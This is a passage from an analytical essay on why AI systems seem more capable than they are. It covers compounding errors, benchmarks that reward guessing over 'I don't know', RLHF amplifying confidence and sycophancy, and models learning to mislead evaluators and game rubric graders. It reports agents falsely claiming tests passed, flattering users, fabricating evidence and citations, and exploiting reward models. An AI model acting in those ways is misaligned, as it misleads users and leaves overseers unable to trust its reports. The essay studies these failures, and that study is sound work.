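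These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier agents. But the effect undermines the simple use of pⁿ, because a p measured on a short task can be too high for a long one. Zhao also found that when the model received the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct halfway value, its error rate fell back to its short-task level. This remedy requires someone to check the halfway value, which is one reason a tool can do well under close supervision and badly when left alone.

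### Starting from scratch every day

Even an agent that stayed on track throughout each task could disappoint over several months if it learned nothing from its work. Dwarkesh Patel made this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours building small tools to help produce the show. Patel rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. Patel's main complaint was that they did not improve, whereas human editors had become very good by noticing what worked.

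A model could pick up Patel's preferences during a session, after a few rewritten paragraphs, but lost them when the session ended. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and writing instructions for the next one. Summaries of earlier work helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

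The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job was valuable but doubted that the lack of it was usually what held models back. Greenblatt replied that in most useful work, models fail first for other reasons, such as being confused or bad at acting on their own. Greenblatt also thought that some extra training would probably fix the models' failures on Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies hadn't made this easy. If that is right, part of Patel's problem was a missing product feature.

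Two projects have since measured how much models gain from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares the same systems with and without access to their earlier attempts. In one of its six kinds of task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, and the labels and formats change halfway through. An agent that remembers what it has worked out needs fewer searches.

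The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the prompt, captured about 25% of the improvement available to it. The same model with a notepad captured 18%, and a system that maintains a playbook of lessons captured 9% and cost the most of any tested. Agents also kept relying on wrong early conclusions after feedback had contradicted them, which could be worse than forgetting in long use.

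The second project shows how quickly this is changing. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure board game ten times, keeping notes, and only the last two games count. Epoch AI compares the result with the score of a model allowed only two games, so that initial skill isn't counted as learning. In July 2026 the difference was zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives after practice, and other leading models reached two or three more.

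An outside audit found that agents let contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes build up in their notes, and that the set-up probably understated how much they could learn. But extending practice to 18 games made little difference. Patel's claim that models don't improve with experience now needs qualification, though ten rounds of one game are very different from six months in an editor's job.

### How well the explanation fits

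If thin capability is the problem, failures should be common in tasks that are long, depend on a lot of context, or are unusual, including those that require facts too rare for a model to have learned. METR's data fit the prediction about length, but in the Remote Labor Index longer projects went no worse. This mismatch is less serious than it looks, because the n in pⁿ is the number of steps a model has to get right, and a drawing that takes a person an hour may take a model very few steps.

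The evidence on context length is clearer. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) cites OpenAI's own test of finding specific passages in long documents. GPT-5.4 scored 97% on short inputs and 37% on inputs of roughly half a million to a million tokens. Kirgis, who also worked on the Princeton study, adds that the latest Claude models did much better. A demonstration seldom involves that much text, but work that draws on a year of a company's correspondence might.

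The gap on any given task has generally narrowed as models improved, as the rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests, but it may not close for the hardest tasks models can do. Ord's 2025 model, combined with METR's finding that time horizons were doubling every seven months, implied that agents would take about a year to go from 50% to 80% reliability on a task, and about four years to go from 50% to 99%. Those estimates assume a constant failure rate, which Ord no longer believes in, and a steady pace of progress, which can change. But any delay leaves a gap, because companies will demonstrate tasks their models have only just become able to do, before the models can do them as reliably as customers want.

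Thin capability can also account for some false reports of success. An agent that cannot detect its mistake will describe the work as finished, and Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their own answers only partly stopped earlier errors from causing later ones. If poor self-assessment were the only cause, models would sometimes underrate their work too, and some do. Kirgis reports that in the Princeton group's tests, GPT-5.4 gave 25% confidence to answers that were right about 75% of the time.

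Thin capability is a much weaker explanation when an agent reports that everything passed even though it can see the error message from a failed test and can explain the failure correctly when asked. A lack of ability explains why the test failed, but not why the agent reported that it passed.

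## How grading that gives nothing for "I don't know" rewards guessing

An agent's false report at the end of a long job could have many causes, so it is easier to analyse a question with one short answer. In May 2025 the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai and three colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

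Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to both causes discussed here. Text prediction leaves a model with gaps in its knowledge, which is a capability shortfall. Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance then favour models that fill the gaps with guesses, which is a simple form of learned performativity. The argument first circulated as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The later *Nature* version added an experiment on four frontier models.

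### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that predicts text well must make certain errors when its training text is finite, even if that text is perfectly accurate. A model could avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only reciting its training documents, but either model would be a poor predictor of text in general.

The proof compares writing with judging. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the kind of text the model learns from, and half picked evenly from all the plausible falsehoods. The task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If E is the set of plausible falsehoods, the rule is to call a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. The theorem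 is then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, m is the share of the pile that it mislabels, and V is the set of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in real text.

The factor of two comes from falsehoods above the cut-off. Each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, since all the falsehoods share half of it equally, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Each therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in judging. The other kind of mistake is a true statement below the cut-off. If a lot of real text falls there, a calibrated model must put a similar share of its own output there. Most of that output is false, because there are few valid statements and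 each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid, including the right one. That makes m one half, and the theorem puts the error rate above 99% (the exact figure is 364 in 365). A model that always answers "I don't know" to such questions avoids the bound only because δ becomes large when the model never gives the dates that appear in real text.

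Training on text prediction works against that escape. If raising or lowering the probability of everything above the cut-off would improve the predictions, training pushes the model in that direction until δ is close to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which tend to be better calibrated than tuned ones.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues need a separate estimate of how many facts a model will be missing, because the theorem does not give that number. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they use the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

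The model may have memorised perfectly the facts it saw only once in training. Those facts matter because they indicate how much the training text left out. Similarly, a birdwatcher whose notebook is full of species seen only once has probably missed many others. Alan Turing turned this reasoning into a formula for estimating how much is missing from a sample. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* adds another step. Since the training text contains no information about a missing birthday, the date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training ends, so no classifier can beat a coin toss on it.

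With N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, the full result holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the result is useful only at large scale. The result is also nearly as strong as possible, because a calibrated model that memorises every fact it sees and guesses evenly on the rest has an error rate of about s.

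Other errors have other causes. Made-up references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though authors, publishers and libraries repeat publication details so often that few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A poor fit between model and task also explains why DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", because models read text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out before answering, counts reliably. This is the kind of improvement we would expect if the errors came from a lack of capability.

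Grading has played no part so far, but the mathematics does not force a finished product to hallucinate. A program that had a list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that post-training could in principle reduce the rate to zero. Avoiding hallucinations does not always require a larger model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, points out that a model with no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

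### Why a guess beats a blank

Most tests of factual knowledge report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, so a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average. Even a birthday picked at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

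Suppose instead that the grader deducts L points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is more than zero only if p is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
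| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A negative number means that "I don't know" would score better. Examiners have used this idea for decades. The American SAT once deducted marks for wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exam has done so too. But to apply the rule, a test-taker needs some idea of p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that, under an equivalent rule, a penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but no information about how likely it is to be right.

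Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that feed four influential public rankings of models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent that admits it cannot fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix. The exception was WildBench, which has a language model grade replies to real users out of ten. A fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, and a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a partly false answer.

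The survey dates from June 2025, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating that year. Scoring has changed somewhat since then. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) noted in September that the leaderboards that rank models still did not score declining to answer as a separate action.

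Two OpenAI models show how badly accuracy can mislead a buyer. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without saying how they would score the answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but someone who relied on its answers would get nearly four times as many falsehoods. When the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy had come from declining to guess rather than from knowing less. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got only about six of them right. It had therefore been declining mostly where it would have been wrong, which suggests that it had a fair sense of which questions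 it could answer.

### What happened when the question stated the penalty

In their main experiment, in February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a method that reduces hallucination would look like an improvement or a step backwards. They gave SimpleQA to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which a model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and if not, it abstained.

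The researchers scored the answers with and without a penalty of 1 for errors. In a separate run, they included the scoring rule in the question, stating it as a reward for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty for errors. They call such questions "open rubric". Each cell below gives the model's score unaided, then with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
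|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models but raised their scores when errors were penalized. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it in every case.

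The two scores together also show how many answers were wrong. Out of every hundred questions, GPT-5 unaided got about 49 right and 44 wrong, and declined 7. With the check, it got 42 right and 14 wrong, and declined 44. The check therefore removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers without giving the model any new facts, but it also removed seven correct ones. The reduction in wrong answers is a rough measure of how much of the hidden failure on these questions came from guessing. However, the check needs extra computation, and a user would still have to look elsewhere for the answers to the other 58 questions.

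By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions unprompted, while Gemini 3 Pro declined about one in a hundred. When the instructions said to answer everything, Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 and the other models' hardly moved. About nine points of its apparent ignorance had therefore been caution. (The models ran on default settings, so the experiment does not rank them fairly.)

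Stating the rule without the check also raised scores, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. The added sentence contained nothing about history or geography, so the gain must have come from information the models already had about which of their answers were shaky but had not been using. This is the best evidence in the experiment for an incentive effect, because telling a model the penalty for an error should change little if the only problem is a lack of capability.

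But the models did not adjust enough. All four abstained more as the stated penalty rose, yet at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero unaided, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model answered fewer than three-quarters of its attempted questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models may have overestimated their chance of being right, which is a lack of ability that changing the marking would not fix by itself. Or their estimates may have been reasonable, but they failed to apply the 75% threshold to them.

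### Misjudging the odds or ignoring them

Other experiments were designed to separate those two failures. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 and asked them how confident they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models answered almost everything, whatever the penalty. Also telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

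The results suggest that different models fail in different ways. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. GPT-4.1-mini reported 91% confidence on average, on questions it mostly got wrong, so its main problem was overconfidence. GPT-5-nano reported only 51% on average and answered anyway. Only about a fifth of its decisions on whether to answer were consistent with its stated confidence.

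When Wang and colleagues used each model's stated confidence to apply the threshold rule for it, all ten scores improved. They take this as a sign that models have useful information about their uncertainty but do not use it. That reading is too generous for this test, because all ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. Much of the gain may have come from answering fewer questions rather than from choosing well which ones to answer.

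The results also conflict with the SimpleQA experiment, where models responded to the stakes. Most of Wang's models were smaller or cheaper, the questions were harder, and the wording was different. An earlier paper, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), had likewise found frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated a penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a partial response. One of its models, Qwen 80B, tended to abstain when its confidence was low, which was also when it was more likely to be wrong. But it gave too little weight to the threshold in its instructions, since a one-point rise in its confidence offset a rise of about one and a half points in the threshold.

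Wording may account for some of the disagreement. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it reduced the rate by less than one percentage point.

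These models responded to having the option of saying "I don't know", not to how that option was scored. Moon also told the models how likely a given answer was to be right, so they didn't have to judge this themselves and only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Better incentives in the prompt will do little for a model that cannot make that comparison.

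Some of GPT-5's improvement from 0.05 to 0.18 could therefore reflect permission to abstain more than a calculation about the penalty. Permission alone is unlikely to explain the results for frontier models, because the four in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more at each higher threshold, when only the number in the instruction had changed. Moon's small models, tested on part of a newer version of SimpleQA, did not abstain detectably more at 90% than at 75%. Larger models therefore seem to have learned, at least partly, to adjust how often they abstain to the threshold.

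### From leaderboards to habits

Even if a model can abstain but doesn't by default, grading may not have taught it to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores to choose their data, algorithms and final models, so when scores reward guessing, developers tend to keep models that guess. The paper does not include a comparison of the same model trained under different marking schemes. In late 2025, before the SimpleQA experiment, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical", and OpenAI concedes in its own summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, which has some interest in an account that blames public leaderboards rather than its own training choices.

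Those choices do matter. A leaderboard can lower a model's score for answering "I don't know", but some developers evidently accept that. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini, and Anthropic released a model that declined to answer a third of the questions in SimpleQA.

Marking may also shape behaviour more directly, though the paper does not test this. In RLVR, a program marks each attempt during training. If it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the proof that abstaining is never the best choice applies directly to the reward used to adjust the model, not just to leaderboard scores. Training then makes lucky guesses more likely but never reinforces "I don't know". *Honesty over Accuracy* replaced that reward with one that also penalises errors, and produced models suited to different levels of risk.

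Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, also objects that Kalai's paper names both capability and incentive without separating them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them by studying made-up references, putting 900 questions in law, science and medicine to 12 open models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for sources also raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. An evaluator that counted sources without looking them up would have preferred the post-trained output.

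All of this fits an incentive to look well supported. But Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to invent was greatest, and it was not. The pattern could also arise simply because models trained to follow instructions supply references when asked. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and that seems right for the grading argument too. The mathematics shows that the marking rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in finished models it caused. Finding that out would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

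Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed remedy has a weakness. Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers in their prompts, even though a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm and a wrong load limit for a lift could kill people. A model that abstained only when given an explicit rule would do well on the reformed tests but keep guessing when people used it at work. The scheme also classes every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, whereas a consultant's report may be mostly right, hedged in places and silent on an important point.

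The instructions for Valentine's scanner nearly stated the stakes, and the models still sent hedged false alarms. An "I don't know" on SimpleQA only leaves the reader without an answer, but a hedged warning takes up an engineer's time. A model could therefore learn to do well on SimpleQA without learning when a doubtful warning is worth sending.

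## How training on human approval rewards confidence and polish

Most requests to AI tools, such as wording a difficult email, have no answer key like SimpleQA's. For these requests, developers use RLHF, which trains the model on people's choices between answers instead. People choose partly on how true and useful an answer is and partly on how it sounds, and the model learns both preferences.

### From people's choices to a tuned model

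The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers fit it so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one raters will pick. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that raters will pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when that answer leads by one point, and 88% of the time when it leads by two.

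Developers then tune the language model to raise its average score. Without some restraint, it could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model (the model as it was before RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − (1/β) × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

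KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. β is the optimisation pressure, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. The ideal solution is

tuned probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(βr) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this. In the ideal case, though, tuning only reweights answers that the model could already give, and an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

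### A small preference, amplified

Suppose a rater who cannot check facts picks a confident answer over a hedged one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, confidence then raises an answer's reward by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Suppose also that half of the starting model's answers are confident, and that 60% of its answers are right whether confident or hedged.

| Optimisation pressure β | Confident answers | Right answers | Confident and wrong |
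|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before tuning) | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% | 35% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% | 39% |

At β = 5, the rater would prefer the tuned model's answer to the starting model's about 54% of the time, although the tuned model is no more accurate. Tuning has also made the model worse calibrated, because it now sounds more confident than its accuracy justifies.

Most raters notice some mistakes. Suppose the rater, given a right and a wrong answer in the same tone, picks the right one 55% of the time. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, tuning at β = 5 raises its accuracy to 80%, so even a weak preference for correct answers can improve accuracy considerably. But if the model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, its accuracy stays at 60%. The shift in tone is the same in both cases, because the model can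 sound sure about anything, whereas a reward for accuracy helps only where the model can sometimes produce the right answer. Learned performativity is therefore likely to show most where the model already lacks capability.

### What raters turned out to prefer

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident-sounding answers affect human raters. The researchers had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, marked their errors and rated their assertiveness. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

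The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply seem more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score far more than getting a fact wrong, a bias much like that of benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

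The evidence that RLHF itself made models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and comparing different companies' models cannot isolate the effect of one stage of training.

Raters can also reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, meaning seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing their mistakes. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

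To see whether preference data encouraged sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, using 23 features. They then used those features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

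More recent work suggests the bias is weaker still. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices, using a model to grade how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. In many pairs the two answers were equally agreeable. Where they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. The figure was about 52% in Community Alignment, which had annotators from five countries. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

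Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not show a general preference for flattery. That seems right, but the 59% preference is almost the same as the one in the example above, which grew a great deal under tuning. They also note that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general.

### When optimisation amplifies the bias

Shapira and colleagues worked out that tuning makes sycophancy worse when, among the answers the starting model would give, those that agree with a user's false belief tend to get higher reward. The effect is small if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. To see how often agreement gets higher reward, they took factual questions in which the user states or hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models.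 The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then had a reward model pick the best of several replies. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and reduced it on the others. The replies used to measure the bias were written under explicit instructions to agree or correct, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for what models write without such instructions. But the second test shows that optimisation can push replies towards the truth or away from it, depending on what the reward model scores higher.

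A reward model can also be wrong in ways that no rater is. It is estimated from a limited number of rater choices, and a model optimised strongly enough against it can exploit its mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and the standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022). Under the formula for the tuned model, it can set in abruptly. Suppose all answers deserve the same score, but the reward model scores one in a thousand of them three points too high. The tuned model produces those answers 2% of the time at β = 1 and 89% of the time at β = 3. This is one reason for the penalty on drifting from the starting model.

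### Human evaluators against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct experiment on whether apparent quality can improve without actual quality improving. Unlike the studies above, it had people judge the same model's work before and after RLHF while the researchers held the correct answers.

They used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a solution to an algorithmic problem. The models were Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Both were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

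The researchers trained the reading model with RLHF in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. There was too little human data on programming to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated how evaluators checked programs. Evaluators in a pilot had written two or three simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators predicted one another's.

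Then 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model had produced the work.

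| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct work barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got right cannot explain the rise. On one version of the reading task, the evaluators' judgments ended up less accurate than chance.

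The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsense, and the model could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics looked relevant. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program written after RLHF passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

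Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong work rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This points to the imperfect rewards as the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious faults in the reading experiment. The code cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When they reran the original code, the tuned model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

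They then fixed the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the whole story.

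The original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design, because people checking answers in a hurry also lack it. The comparison is fair for the reward model, since nobody can properly read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes, but it is a weaker defence of hiding the story from the model that had to answer the question. The paper had described its set-up as ordinary RLHF and did not mention the cuts.

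The reading result therefore shows what approval training does when the model cannot find the answer and the grader cannot check it. Some real work is like that, but the result does not show what RLHF does in general. The programming result is less doubtful. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the human evaluations.

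### Leaderboards and the over-agreeable GPT-4o

Public preference leaderboards have the same weakness as the reward model, because they also count choices by people who may not check the answers. Wen and colleagues say these votes often come from anonymous, untrained users who spend about a minute on each. On the Elo scale, a common way of turning votes into ratings, a model that wins 60% of its comparisons with another is rated about 70 points higher. If voters prefer confident answers like the one in the example, one of two equally accurate models could gain that lead by sounding more confident.

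The Chatbot Arena votes contain some of this bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the margin was about two points the other way. These figures measure how people vote, not how far style has moved any particular model up the rankings. But a developer who trains on such votes and checks progress on the same kind of leaderboard would not discover the bias.

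OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable". A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

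The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up is an especially risky reward because the person rating the reply also asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models because the raters share any misconception in their question.

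Before the release, automatic evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI admitted in its first statement (quoted in Willison, 2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use changes over time. The model did well in brief trials and badly in wider use, and a change of reward was the likely cause. But OpenAI published no comparison that changed only the thumbs-up signal, so it is unclear from this case how much that signal contributed.

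### When the grader is another model

Developers increasingly use a language model to grade answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria). This removes the rater's fatigue, but the answers are still hard to check. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop that allows 30 days to return electronics. A grader that looks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give high marks to a fluent reply that promises 60 days.

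The researchers measured how easily rubrics fail by having one model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model graded the answers, and a third, which was not given the grades, judged whether each high-scoring answer was really a cheat. The attempts succeeded 46.4% of the time with rubrics they had derived from human preferences, and 36.0% of the time after they reworded the criteria to close loopholes. These figures are rough, since human annotators agreed with only about 73% of the cheats the third model identified.

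The success rate is for deliberate attacks, so it does not predict how often ordinary training would produce such answers, though training also selects for whatever scores well. More detailed criteria were not a simple fix, because they gave the attacker a more precise target, and some other rubrics in the comparison were harder to fool. Agreement between several graders did not guarantee safety, because they can all miss the same trick.

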